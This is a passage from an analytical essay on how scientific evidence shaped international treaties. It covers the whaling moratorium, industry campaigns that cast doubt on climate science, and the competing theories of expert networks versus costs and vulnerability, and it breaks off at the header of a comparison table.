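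The Scientific Committee had recommended continuing to hunt several stocks, including a catch of 1,690 minke whales a year in the north-east Atlantic, and had not recommended a ban on all commercial whaling. The 1946 convention requires decisions to be "based on scientific findings", and Switzerland abstained partly because it thought the proposal broke this rule. Norway's commissioner called the proposal an abdication of scientific responsibility.

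The seven opponents were the countries that still hunted whales commercially and had no plans to stop. Countries without whalers could also join, which explains why other governments drew the opposite conclusion from the same doubtful data. A country with no whalers gave up almost nothing under a ban, so even a small chance of losing a species was enough to justify one. Spain, which was already phasing out its industry, voted in favour.

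The conservationist governments also bargained. To keep the whaling states in the Commission, they abstained when it raised catch limits for the three years before the ban. Members then allowed Japan to catch 850 sperm whales from a stock they had closed the year before because of doubts about its size, and allowed Peru to catch 165 of the Bryde's whales that most of the scientists wanted to protect completely. They thus allowed these catches in 1983 despite the uncertainty that was a reason for the seemingly permanent rule starting in 1986.

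The moratorium mainly changed what happened when members could not agree on a catch limit. At the meeting that adopted it, they failed to agree on one for north-east Atlantic minkes, which left that hunt unregulated for 1983, though Norway promised to stay within a catch of 1,690. Under the ban, the limit would instead stay at zero, and a whaling country would need three-quarters of the votes to raise it. This gave whaling countries a strong interest in producing good data for the first time.

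Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union filed objections to the moratorium, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983 in return for keeping its quotas until the moratorium began, according to a report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive. Japan withdrew its objection in stages in 1987 and 1988. American law gave it a reason to, because a country that undermined the Commission's rules would lose at least half its fish allocation in American waters.

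### Uncertainty and the moral argument

Some delegates opposed whaling regardless of how many whales there were. Antigua's delegate said in Brighton that "the humane aspect is the overriding concern", and St Lucia's delegate compared killing sperm whales to melting down Rodin statues for dinner plates. But a British delegate had told the Commission a year earlier that his government wanted "a moratorium and not a permanent ban", and might consider lifting it if whalers could show that some hunting was safe and that their killing methods were satisfactory. In 1979 Sweden had offered to discuss reopening the hunt once scientists had filled the gaps in their knowledge.

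A reliable count can resolve the Swedish argument but not the Antiguan one. Britain's second condition falls between the two, because a better harpoon might satisfy it. The Norwegian agriculture department had estimated in 1981 that the non-explosive harpoon killed quickly in perhaps 20 per cent of cases, and the Commission had already voted to ban that weapon.

Morishita (2013), a Japanese fisheries official, relies on such statements in *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium* to argue that governments agreed to a temporary pause. Morishita is right about the text, which provides for new limits. But delegates had a tactical reason to describe the ban in scientific terms, because the convention required a scientific basis and wavering governments cared about having one. The exception for indigenous hunters also shows that members considered more than whale numbers. The United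 States defended Alaskan hunting of bowhead whales, of which fewer than 4,000 remained, while supporting a ban on hunting minkes, which numbered in the hundreds of thousands.

### A method for safe catches

After the vote, the Scientific Committee began a thorough review of the stocks and spent eight years developing a new way to set catch limits, the Revised Management Procedure, which uses past catches and regular surveys of the whales at sea. Scientists no longer had to treat one estimate of a stock's growth as correct. They simulated stocks on a computer, fed the procedure wrong data, and kept a rule only if the simulated whales survived. In the invented example above, they would test whether a rule protected the stock in the bottom row. Hammond and Donovan (2024) describe the principle as taking scientific uncertainty explicitly into account.

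Under this procedure, whalers could not hunt a stock below 54 per cent of its original size, and catch limits on other stocks would let those stocks grow to more than 70 per cent. The Scientific Committee supported the procedure unanimously. By then surveys had also shown that Antarctic minkes numbered several hundred thousand.

At Kyoto in May 1993 the Commission declined to adopt the procedure. The Scientific Committee's chairman, Philip Hammond of Britain's Marine Mammal Research Unit, resigned. In The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*, he said the reasons "were nothing to do with science, they were political". He asked in his resignation letter what the point of a scientific committee was if members treated its unanimous advice with contempt. Adopting the procedure would not have ended the ban, because members still had to agree on how to inspect the hunt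 and kill whales humanely. A reader replied in The Independent's *Politics and science in the whaling debate* that nobody outside the committee had yet confirmed its simulations.

The Commission accepted the procedure in 1994 but decided not to use it until inspectors could enforce the limits. The International Whaling Commission's *Statement issued at the conclusion of the special Commissioners' meeting* (2002) lists what members were still discussing eight years later, including observers on ships, a DNA register of every whale killed and who would pay. Korea's records show that enforcement was a real concern. But some governments would have voted against whaling even with perfect inspection. The UK Government's *The International Whaling Commission* states that Britain opposes all whaling except limited hunting by indigenous people. In 1994 the Commission also closed the Southern Ocean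 to commercial whaling "irrespective of the conservation status" of the whales there, so whale counts could not affect the closure.

### Norway, Iceland and Japan

Norway had never withdrawn its objection, so the ban did not bind it. It resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and allowed its whalers 296 minkes that year, 136 of them for research. Iceland had voted against the ban but filed no objection. It left the Commission in 1992, rejoined in 2002 with a reservation exempting it from the ban, and resumed commercial hunting in 2006.

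Japan continued to kill hundreds of whales a year under a clause that lets governments license whaling for research, and sold the meat. In 2010 the Commission's leaders proposed a ten-year compromise under which members would tolerate some whaling in return for much smaller catches, but governments could not agree on it. In September 2018 the Commission voted down a Japanese proposal to resume commercial whaling. Japan left the Commission on 30 June 2019 and began commercial whaling in its own waters the next day.

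*Catch limits for western North Pacific sei, Bryde's and common minke whales*, by Japan's RMP Team, reports limits calculated with the Commission's own procedure. The calculation used a target of about 60 per cent of a stock's original size, which is less cautious than the Commission's target of more than 70 per cent. Japan, which is outside the Commission, is therefore using a version of a method that the Commission developed but has never applied.

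The new evidence gave these three governments a respectable reason to hunt again, but it did not change their minds, since all of them had voted against the ban in 1982. Money does not explain Japan's departure well, because Japanese people now eat about 5,000 tonnes of whale meat a year, down from 200,000 in the 1960s. Japan's officials had long objected to a rule that would stay the same whatever scientists found.

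### Science ignored, or precaution vindicated

Hammond and Morishita both think the Commission ignored its scientists, though Hammond did not call for whaling to resume. Minke whales made up 10,867 of the 12,371 whales allowed under the 1983 catch limits, so the ban mainly protected the most abundant species. Even the Seychelles' delegate, who argued for a lower limit, accepted that southern minkes were in no danger of extinction.

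Whaling was already in decline before the 1982 vote, and the Commission had banned the killing of humpbacks in the Antarctic by 1963 and of fin whales there in 1976. The best-documented recoveries, such as humpback populations growing by about 10 per cent a year, began with those earlier rules. Clare Perry of the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, therefore gave the moratorium too much credit when she told Mongabay (2026) that it had "literally saved the great whales from extinction". The moratorium did stop hunts of small, badly counted stocks such as Peru's Bryde's whales.

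The stronger case for precaution is that whalers had moved from blue whales to fin whales, then to sei whales and minkes, as each species became scarce. Governments in 1982 had good reason to expect minkes to become scarce too. During a pause, whalers would lose some years of catches, whereas an overhunted stock might need many decades to recover. The decision was sound even if minkes were safe, much as West Germany's sulphur limits were worthwhile even though its forests were not dying. By the same reasoning, governments had to review the pause when the science improved, as it had for minkes by 1994. Since then the ban on hunting them has depended on doubts about enforcement and on moral objections to whaling. Sidney Holt, one of the three scientists appointed in 1960 and a supporter of the ban, writes in an essay published by Ocean Sentry that members have not used the procedure for "essentially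 political reasons", mainly their failure to agree on enforcement.

The ban survived again at the Commission's meeting in Hobart, which ended on 2 October 2026. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026) reports that a resolution offering a path back to commercial whaling never reached a vote. Antigua and Barbuda sponsored the resolution, and St Lucia was among the co-sponsors. Both had made moral arguments for the ban in 1982.

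Norway's quota is 1,400 minke whales a year, though its whalers usually kill far fewer. Japan authorised a catch of 412 whales for 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *Iceland resumes whale hunt despite growing protest* (2026) reports that Iceland's hunters went out in June after two years without a hunt, and that government scientists advised killing no more than 150 fin whales. The hunters have killed 80, and the government is now considering a permanent ban. WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026) reports that some harpooned whales take up to two hours to die, and that tourists eat most of the meat.

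## Industry campaigns against the evidence

Whaling states had little reason to settle doubts about whale numbers while those doubts let them keep hunting. Companies that sell chemicals, cigarettes and fossil fuels have gone further and paid people to promote doubt. Climate change is the main case, because the evidence grew stronger for thirty years while governments' commitments stayed weak. Company records show that some of the doubt was insincere, but it is much harder to show that governments made weak commitments because of it.

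### Five ways to contest a finding

An industry can pay for research likely to help it. The American National Association of Manufacturers set up the Global Climate Coalition in 1989, and power, coal, steel and rail companies made up almost half its members. In *Advocating inaction*, the sociologist Robert Brulle (2022) pieces together the coalition's history from tax filings, testimony, archives and interviews. Just before the 1995 climate conference in Berlin, the coalition sponsored a report by the forecasting company AccuWeather, which found no increase in severe weather. Climate scientists dismissed the report as inaccurate and pointed to contrary government data. The coalition also promoted scientists who rejected the mainstream view, though Brulle could not establish whether it paid them.

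Companies can also draw attention to what scientists don't yet know. A 1988 internal memo described the oil company Exxon's public strategy, which was to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. A company can do this without making a false statement, since every field has open questions.

People who demand proof treat those questions as a reason to wait. In 2000 Lee Raymond, the chief executive of ExxonMobil, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to "justify drastic measures". This argument treats any p below 1 as zero, but the hypothetical state in the first section gained by joining once p passed 0.25. The US Congress had rejected this standard of proof for CFCs in 1977. Benedick recalls an adviser to President Nixon saying that suspect chemicals, unlike citizens, should not be presumed innocent until proven guilty.

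High cost estimates affect C, the cost side of the joining condition. The coalition's first commissioned study, in July 1989, predicted that cutting carbon emissions by 20 per cent by 2000 would raise power costs by 20 per cent for industry and 15 per cent for households. A 1998 study put the cost of the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty to set binding limits on greenhouse gases, at $2,700 for a family of four. Paul Bernstein, a major author of the coalition's studies, later said that they had deliberately not examined in full the cost of doing nothing. Readers therefore had little to compare these estimates with.

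Companies have also had their own people on government delegations. Benedick says that executives often sat on the European Community's official delegations during the ozone talks, which helps to explain the instruction he saw on the letterhead of the CFC maker Atochem. Their presence does not prove obstruction, though, since American negotiators relied on industry experts for facts about individual chemicals.

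### CFCs, acid rain and tobacco

CFC makers fought controls for a decade after 1974, but the American companies accepted them sooner than their European rivals, once DuPont could expect to sell substitutes. The American companies also stayed out of the attempt by officials in Washington to weaken the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Benedick calls them more pragmatic than ideological.

Britain's state electricity company, the Central Electricity Generating Board, argued in the early 1980s that nobody had shown its sulphur was killing Norwegian fish. In 1983 it and the National Coal Board gave the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, £5 million for a five-year study with Norwegian and Swedish scientists. Critics saw this as a way to delay action. But the scientists were independent, and they confirmed that acid from the air was damaging the lakes. In 1986, before the study ended, the government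 agreed to fit sulphur-removal equipment at some large power stations.

The tobacco companies' campaign was more secretive. In 1999 Gro Harlem Brundtland, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO), appointed a committee to read internal company documents that American lawsuits had made public. The committee reported in 2000 that the companies had tried for years to subvert the WHO's work on tobacco. They had used organisations that appeared independent and experts with hidden financial ties to the industry, and had tried to turn other United Nations agencies against the WHO. Most of these documents concern earlier programmes, because formal talks on a tobacco treaty began only in October 2000. Governments nevertheless adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in 2003, and more than 180 states have joined. One article requires member states to protect their health policies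 from the industry's commercial interests.

Tobacco control is easier to agree on than climate policy because a government that taxes cigarettes and bans their advertising protects its own citizens whatever other states do, and it collects the tax. A state that cuts carbon emissions pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with every other state, so it has much more reason to free ride. Opponents of a climate treaty therefore started with an easier task than the tobacco companies did.

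### The Global Climate Coalition and Kyoto

The success of the ozone treaty helped provoke the campaign over climate. Brulle cites research showing that companies formed the coalition partly to avoid mandatory cuts like those the Montreal Protocol had imposed on chemical firms. They were also reacting to what they considered an alarmist presentation by the NASA scientist James Hansen in summer 1988. That year governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess climate research for them. Benedick had proposed such a body in 1987, and some American officials hostile to environmental rules supported him because they expected it to give governments more control over the science.

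The 1992 climate convention contained no binding cuts, as the coalition had wanted, and the coalition urged the Senate to approve it. But in Berlin in 1995 the convention's members agreed to negotiate binding limits. That December the IPCC concluded that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". The same month, the coalition's own scientists told it in a memo that virtually all the dissenters' scientific arguments were false.

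The coalition nevertheless joined an attack on Ben Santer, the lead author of the IPCC chapter that supported the conclusion. Critics accused him of removing references to uncertainty for political reasons. The IPCC's chairman answered the charges, and most delegates thought them baseless. In July 1996 governments endorsed the IPCC's report, and the United States then began to support mandatory cuts. The oil company BP left the coalition that October.

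After failing to discredit the science with governments, the coalition turned to arguments about cost and fairness. It worked with Senators Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel to build support for a resolution that the United States should not sign a climate treaty that would seriously harm its economy or would not also bind developing countries. The Senate passed it 95 to 0 in July 1997. That September, the coalition and several trade associations launched a $13 million advertising campaign on the theme "It's not global and it won't work". The coalition's own recorded spending from 1994 to 2001 totalled only $8.3 million.

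Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol that December. It required developed countries to cut emissions to about 5 per cent below their 1990 level by 2012 but exempted developing countries, so it did not meet one of the Senate's conditions. The Clinton administration signed it but never submitted it to the Senate. In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected it, citing the exemption of China and India, the harm to the American economy and gaps in scientific knowledge. The coalition had lost its main purpose and soon disbanded.

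### What Exxon's scientists projected

The best evidence that some of the doubt was insincere comes from the industry's own research. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes examined 32 internal company documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists, and found 16 projections of global temperature dating from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists built or ran the models for 12 of these, usually with academic colleagues, and took the other four from outside work.

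The researchers compared each projection with observed warming, up to 2019 at the latest. They counted a projection as accurate if its rate of warming matched the observed rate within the statistical uncertainty. Ten of the 16 projections were accurate, or 63 per cent. Several projections came from the same graph, and counting each graph or table once gives ten out of 12, or 83 per cent. On average the company's scientists had projected warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, compared with 0.19 ± 0.03°C for 18 academic and government models.

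Projections with wide error bars pass this test more easily. But the researchers also scored how closely each projection followed the observed temperatures, with 100 per cent meaning a perfect match. The company's projections averaged 67 per cent, and the independent models averaged 69 per cent.

In documents written between 1979 and 1985, Exxon's scientists estimated when human-caused warming would become detectable. Their middle estimate was 2000, give or take five years, and the IPCC announced in 1995 that such warming had been detected. Yet in 2004 ExxonMobil was still saying that uncertainty limited its ability to judge "the human role in recent climate change".

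Two of the paper's three authors have given expert advice in lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns urging investors to sell their shares in the industry. The Rockefeller Family Fund paid for part of the work, according to the catalogue entry for Supran and colleagues. ExxonMobil and its defenders have rejected similar accusations. But the projections come from the company's own records, so others can repeat the comparison.

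The study is better evidence of the company's motives than of its influence on governments. Five of the 12 documents that contained projections were published papers, and independent scientists were publishing the same results. Exxon misrepresented what it knew, but governments that asked their own scientists could still learn the main facts.

### Stronger evidence and weak commitments

The table compares the IPCC's successive judgements about human responsibility for warming with what governments did in the following years.

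| Year | IPCC's judgement | What governments did next |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Clear detection unlikely for a decade or more | Signed a convention without binding cuts (1992) |
| 1995 | Balance of evidence suggests a human influence | Adopted Kyoto, with cuts for developed countries only (1997) |
| 2001 | Humans likely caused most recent warming (over 66%) | Brought Kyoto into force without the United States (2005) |
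| 2007 | Very likely (over 90%) | Failed to agree a binding treaty in Copenhagen (2009) |
| 2013 | Extremely likely (over 95%) | Adopted the Paris Agreement, under which each state sets its own target (2015) |
| 2021 | Unequivocal that humans have warmed the climate | The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time (2026) |

The joining condition may partly explain why greater certainty changed so little. A government that put p, the probability that humans were responsible, at 0.66 in 2001 and at 1 twenty years later would have raised its estimate of the expected damage by only about half. If C, the cost of joining, was more than one and a half times the expected benefit in 2001, joining could become worthwhile only with evidence of greater damage or cheaper energy, however certain the government became that humans were responsible.

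The United States has also moved both toward and away from the Paris Agreement, although the evidence has moved in only one direction. It joined in 2016 under President Obama, left in 2020 under President Trump and rejoined in 2021 under President Biden. Trump ordered a second exit on his first day back in office, and it took effect on 27 January 2026 (United Nations, 2025). The party in power explains these changes much better than any scientific finding does.

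Trump went further on 7 January 2026, when he ordered the United States out of 66 international organisations and treaties, including the 1992 climate convention and the IPCC, according to the research organisation WRI's *STATEMENT* (2026). The United Nations (2026) received formal notice on 27 February that the country was leaving the convention, so the withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027. Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a later president who wanted to rejoin the agreement would have to rejoin the convention too.

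For the second year running, the United States sent no delegation to the annual climate conference, which opened in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. Gelles and Friedman (2026), in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*, also report that the government has cut support for climate research and that Trump has called global warming the "greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world". Democratic politicians attended unofficially after their party's victories in that month's congressional elections and promised to return to the Paris Agreement, according to Volcovici (2026), in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*.

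The president of the 2025 conference said in Folha de Pernambuco's *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago* (2026) that no other country had followed the United States out of either treaty. But those that stayed are not doing enough. At the start of the year the United Nations estimated that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, against a goal of well below 2°C, and that the American exit would add only about 0.1°C, according to Anews' *US exit from Paris climate agreement takes effect* (2026). In October UNEP projected more warming than it had a year earlier, Associated Press' *UN projections say world is losing ground in fight to curb climate* (2026) reported. VOV's *Mỹ rút khỏi Thỏa thuận Paris khiến triển vọng khí hậu* attributes the increase partly to the American withdrawal and revised estimates of past emissions. It also reports that American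 emissions rose by about 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's.

### How much the campaigns explain

The best-known argument that manufactured doubt caused delay is *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes, who also worked on the Exxon study, and Erik Conway. The book follows a few prominent American scientists who disputed the evidence on tobacco, acid rain, ozone and climate in turn. Frederick Seitz, for example, directed a research programme for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds before he attacked Santer's chapter in the *Wall Street Journal*. Oreskes and Conway argue that these men acted mainly from hostility to government regulation. In an overview of research on organised opposition to climate action, Brulle (2020) concludes that this opposition influenced both public perceptions and policy.

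The rival explanation is that high costs and uneven burdens would have delayed action even without the campaign. The Senate's 1997 resolution set conditions about the economy and developing countries, not the science, and John Kerry, who later became Biden's climate envoy, voted for it. Since 34 senators can block a treaty, even if lobbying had won over half of the 95 who voted for the resolution, the rest could still have stopped the Kyoto Protocol. Some senators may have meant their vote only as advice to the negotiators, which would also make the campaign's victory smaller. When the coalition tried to raise money for another campaign in 1998, most members refused because they considered the resolution and Republican control of the Senate enough to stop the treaty.

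American lobbying does not easily explain why emissions also rose in China and Indonesia in 2025. Free riding can explain it, because it affects every state, whether or not its voters have heard from scientists paid by oil companies.

Cost and industry campaigning were not separate causes of senators' opposition to the treaty, because lobbyists had helped to shape beliefs about its cost. In August 1998 a trade newsletter citing a coalition study put the cost of Clinton's climate plan at up to $120 billion, while the White House estimated $7 billion to $12 billion. The coalition's upper figure was 10 to 17 times higher. The White House also had reasons to publish a low number, and its estimate assumed that countries could trade emission permits widely. But senators who thought the treaty too expensive were partly relying on figures that its opponents had paid for.

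There is less direct evidence of the coalition's influence. The talking points for a White House meeting with the coalition in June 2001 included the line that the president "rejected Kyoto, in part, based on input from you", but officials often flatter their supporters in this way. Many of the coalition's other claims of success come from its public relations adviser and from its reports to the manufacturers' association, and both the adviser and the association wanted to see results. Brulle himself notes that several other coalitions, companies and think tanks were also lobbying at the time.

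Europe is a poor comparison for judging the campaigns' effect because Kyoto's costs were lower there. The European Union ratified the protocol, but its emissions had already fallen after East German industry collapsed and Britain switched from coal to gas. The campaigns probably strengthened opposition in the United States, but Kyoto would probably have failed there without them. Their larger effect may have come later. The Senate approved the 1992 climate convention by voice vote, whereas American climate policy now reverses when the presidency changes party. Decades of advertising and lobbying plausibly contributed to that partisan division, though there is no good way to measure how much.

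### Telling honest dispute from manufactured doubt

Some challenges to the evidence for treaties have been correct. Scientists who doubted that West Germany's forests were dying were right, as were those who thought the first nuclear winter calculations exaggerated the cooling. Supporters of treaties also exaggerate. Benedick says that some environmental groups became alarmist about warming after the hot summer of 1988, which provoked a reaction from industry. He is equally critical of sceptics who cite the Heidelberg Appeal, a 1992 statement with more than 4,000 signatures, as proof that scientists reject the danger of warming, even though the statement does not mention the climate.

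Knowing who funded a study isn't enough to judge it. When the British government stopped funding the team that had found the ozone hole, American chemical companies funded it instead, and British power companies funded the study that confirmed the case against them. Both groups of companies accepted the risk that the results would go against them. The Global Climate Coalition's cost studies carried less risk because they left out most of what might have favoured action.

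How critics respond to new evidence also helps show whether their doubts depend on it. DuPont decided to stop making CFCs in the same month that the Ozone Trends Panel blamed the chemicals for Antarctic ozone loss. ExxonMobil did not change its public position when scientists detected the warming its own staff had predicted. Governments can ask critics in advance which result would change their minds, and check later whether it did.

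Honest critics also hold their own claims to the standard of proof they demand from others. The coalition wanted near-certainty about a changing atmosphere, but it published an estimate of what a treaty would cost a family of four, which depends on guesses about technology and prices many years ahead. West Germany's expert council was more consistent when it recommended only the sulphur cuts that could be justified without the forest claim.

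Private records are the best evidence of bad faith because they can show that a company did not believe its public claims, but they usually appear too late to help. The Exxon memos became public in 2015, fourteen years after Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol. Meanwhile, governments have to judge the argument as well as the person making it, since a paid critic can still be right. They can have other laboratories repeat the work, as when British and American government chemists retested the yellow rain samples.

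## Expert networks compared with costs and vulnerability

A government that can't check a scientific claim itself has to rely on people who can. In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas argued that networks of such experts shape treaties by telling governments what their interests are. Two years later Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta argued that a state's position depends mainly on how much damage it expects and what the remedy would cost. Both sides used the ozone talks as evidence.

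### How experts gain influence

Haas defines an epistemic community more narrowly than a profession. According to his *Introduction*, its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Economists as a whole are a profession, but Keynesian economists could form an epistemic community because they also agree on what governments should do. Members of a lobby may agree on policy too, but Haas expects experts to withdraw from the debate if evidence undermines their beliefs about causes, and a lobby to carry on.

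In this theory, a crisis, a failed policy or a startling finding can leave leaders unsure what is in their interest, or even who their political allies are. They turn to experts, who explain the causes, say who would gain and lose from each option, and rule some options out. Some of those experts take posts in ministries and international agencies, where their views can outlast the crisis. In the joining condition, the experts estimate p, D and C, which the government doesn't know.

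Haas describes one school of thought in which leaders defer to anyone with credible technical advice, and another in which they take only the advice that serves ends they already have. He adds that leaders who consult experts for political cover are sometimes persuaded by them. But he does not claim that leaders simply obey experts, and he says the distribution of power between states limits what any expert network can achieve.

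*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross 2013) brings together conditions that later researchers added. Experts have more influence when they can reach the top decision-makers, when leaders are unhappy with existing policy, when the debate is only beginning, and when the data are numerical and concern nature rather than society. It also helps if their goals suit existing institutions. Anthony Zito, who studied European acid rain policy, concluded that experts have the most influence early, before anyone knows what a change will cost.

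Climate scientists met several of these conditions. They had quantitative data, studied a natural system, and had access to governments through the IPCC. But by the 1990s, governments also had estimates of what emissions cuts would cost, and the cuts would have disrupted their whole energy systems.

### Evidence from the Mediterranean and the ozone layer

Haas first made his case with the Mediterranean Action Plan, a programme against marine pollution that the coastal states adopted in 1975. He argued that the plan gave more authority to ecologists inside national administrations, who then pushed their governments to comply and accept broader rules. Algeria had seen pollution control as an obstacle to its development, but it became a supporter as ecologists gained influence there.

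Comparing countries around one sea is a good design because they shared much the same problem. But a government that already intended to reduce pollution had a reason to hire ecologists, so the appointments may have been partly an effect of the policy.

Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), a study of efforts to protect the ozone layer, draws on documents and more than 35 interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, where UNEP has its headquarters. It describes atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials who gathered data, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and gained control of some decision-making channels. Haas considers their influence on the United States and DuPont their most important achievement, because it changed the situation every other government and company faced. Other states could therefore have responded to American pressure and new markets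 without being persuaded by the science.

*The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart of the people Haas identified, includes Molina, Rowland, Farman and the NASA scientist Robert Watson. It also includes Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, and John Negroponte, an assistant secretary of state. If the network includes the officials who made American policy, it is bound to look influential in Washington. Haas's claim is stronger if scientists convinced those officials first, but showing that would require records of what each official believed beforehand.

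Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue that DuPont changed its position out of economic interest, because CFCs were becoming less profitable, it had already identified promising alternatives, and international rules offered it a better market. But the timing of its reversal, in the same month as the Ozone Trends Panel's report, fits Haas's account better.

### Divided experts and selective governments

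Experts often disagree, and Haas accepts that when they do, governments tend to decide on political grounds. The physicists who disputed the value of missile defence and the modellers who disputed nuclear winter all had respectable credentials. Adler (1992) found that even the American arms control community was made up of factions that shared ground against common rivals. Cross replies that networks vary in strength, and that those with close personal ties and a shared professional culture can overcome internal disagreements and persuade outsiders. This is plausible, but researchers who already know which group won may judge that group to have been more united.

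Governments also choose whom to listen to. Soviet leaders listened to a biologist who promised new weapons, and the European Community got much of its ozone data from CFC makers. Critics whom Cross discusses add that experts may be serving their careers or their countries, and that they need political allies and have to bargain like everyone else. If a government consults only experts who already agree with it, its decision to follow their advice is weak evidence that they influenced it.

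The best evidence against the objection that leaders choose experts who already agree with them is that some leaders have acted on unwelcome advice. Eisenhower, for example, gave up his aim of a complete test ban after his scientists lowered their estimates of what a monitoring network could identify.

### Pushers, draggers and the states between

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta classify states by how much the pollution would harm them, which they call ecological vulnerability, and by their abatement costs.

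| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low abatement cost** | Bystander | Pusher |
| **High abatement cost** | Dragger | Intermediate |

Pushers are states that demand strict rules, and draggers are states that resist them. Intermediates would benefit from a treaty but would find it expensive, while bystanders could comply cheaply but have little to gain. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta expect intermediates and bystanders to take positions between those of pushers and draggers.

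To test its explanation on the ozone and sulphur protocols, *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* divides states into high and low groups for abatement cost and vulnerability, using averages or cut-off points. It measures abatement cost as a share of national income, so that a small country's effort counts as much as a large one's. For ozone, it uses skin cancer rates to indicate vulnerability. The paper acknowledges that skin cancer has other causes, but there were too few countries to separate them statistically. For sulphur, it uses the European monitoring data, maps of critical loads, and cost estimates by the institute that built the RAINS model.

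The predictions for ozone were mostly right. The main exceptions were West Germany, which the scheme classified as a dragger, and the United States, which it classified as an intermediate. Both supported large cuts by the end of the talks. The predictions for sulphur were less accurate, because only the pushers behaved as predicted, and most of the other states did little whichever group they were in.

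The United States fits the table poorly partly because the table compares states with one another, whereas the condition for joining compares a state's own costs with its own benefits. The United States may have faced high costs by international standards, but the EPA estimated the benefits at about 170 times those costs. On those figures, the country had a strong reason to push for a treaty.

West Germany had large CFC makers, so costs alone don't explain why it stopped defending them in 1987. Alarm over its forests and the rise of the Greens had made environmental damage politically dangerous, a factor missing from both axes of the table. Its 1990 announcement that it would phase out CFCs by 1995 fits the theory better, because the government had concluded that substitutes for nearly all uses were close to commercial sale.

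In this theory, scientific evidence matters when it changes what a government believes about its own vulnerability. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta suggest, for example, that China would favour larger cuts in greenhouse gases if it came to see its low-lying coast as more exposed to rising seas. West Germany's reversal on sulphur is their best case. But the sulphur test relied on data from 1991, six years after the protocol, and on how much acid ecosystems could tolerate, whereas German officials in 1982 were reacting to a forecast, later proved wrong, that their forests would die. Testing the theory properly would require the estimates that officials had at the time, because the theory will always seem to fit if a researcher infers a government's fears from the policy it chose.

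The 2002 article extends the reasoning to compliance. It predicts that vulnerable states with low costs will do at least what a treaty requires once they have signed, and may do much of it without signing. It predicts little or no compliance from states with high costs and low vulnerability, even if they have signed. West Germany behaved like the first group, meeting the sulphur target seven years early under its own laws.

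### Later tests

An earlier statistical study, Sprinz's *Why Countries Support International Environmental Agreements* (1992), found that damage and cost did not fully explain which European states backed the sulphur protocol and a declaration on nitrogen oxides. Sprinz combined pollution data, opinion surveys and expert interviews. He found support both for explanations based on where pollution fell and for those based on domestic politics, such as green parties, polluting industries and firms that sold pollution-control equipment.

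Climate change has been a harder test of the explanation based on costs and vulnerability. Ian Rowlands estimated both for 24 countries and sorted them into pushers, draggers and intermediates. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta report that 11 of the 24 behaved as predicted. Random guessing among three equally likely answers would get eight right on average, and 11 or more about one time in seven, so the result adds little support for the explanation.

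Results for the Paris Agreement were similar. In an undergraduate thesis, *Explaining the Negotiating Positions of Countries Within the Paris Agreement*, Schuster (2018) found that the four-way table predicted countries' positions exactly in about a third of cases and approximately in about two thirds. With four categories, guessing would be exactly right about a quarter of the time. According to Schuster, two published studies also found that vulnerability to climate change was a poor guide to national policy, and one of them concluded that a country's institutions predicted its commitment better.

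Free riding may explain why vulnerability predicts so little here. A low-lying island with tiny emissions can't protect itself by cutting them, so its vulnerability gives it a reason to demand cuts from others. Studies may therefore find that vulnerability predicts what countries demand better than it predicts what they cut.

### Which knowledge counts, and whose

Both theories treat scientific knowledge as a single thing that governments have more or less of. In a 2003 article, the political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov separated knowledge of a problem's extent, its causes and its consequences, and compared ozone depletion with deforestation. Before the Montreal Protocol, measurements of ozone loss were unreliable outside Antarctica, but scientists understood that a thinner layer would harm people in every country. By contrast, governments had good figures on how much forest was disappearing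 and why, but little reliable evidence that the loss in one country harmed others, and they did not agree on a forest treaty. Dimitrov concluded that knowledge of cross-border consequences matters most, because it lets states work out their interests.

Part of this finding follows from the purpose of treaties, since a state that is damaging only itself can stop without one. The sulphur case also qualifies the finding, because West Germany knew that its sulphur was reaching Scandinavia but resisted limits until it feared for its own trees. Climate change shows that such knowledge isn't sufficient either.

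In *Global Environmental Assessments*, a 2006 collection of case studies, Ronald Mitchell, William Clark, David Cash and Nancy Dickson found that a scientific assessment influences people who see it as relevant to their decisions, scientifically credible, and fair to their interests. Audiences can judge the same report differently. How scientists and users work together on a report often matters more than the final document, because participants learn to trust the methods. The three qualities can also conflict. For example, letting governments take part can make a report seem fairer to them but less independent to scientists.

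These distinctions explain some failures that neither main theory covers well. The whaling scientists' new procedure was credible, but it calculated how many whales hunters could safely take, and some governments no longer wanted any hunting. The first UN report on radiation relied heavily on work from two countries that were testing bombs, which gave other countries a reason to doubt its fairness. The Indian diplomat who called ozone a rich man's problem thought the issue was not India's, but he did not dispute the chemistry.

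### The cases compared

The next table applies both theories to all the cases. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta wrote about pollution, so for the weapons cases the table replaces abatement cost with the value of the weapon or test a state gives up.

| Case | Term the evidence changed | What else was at work | Which theory predicts better |
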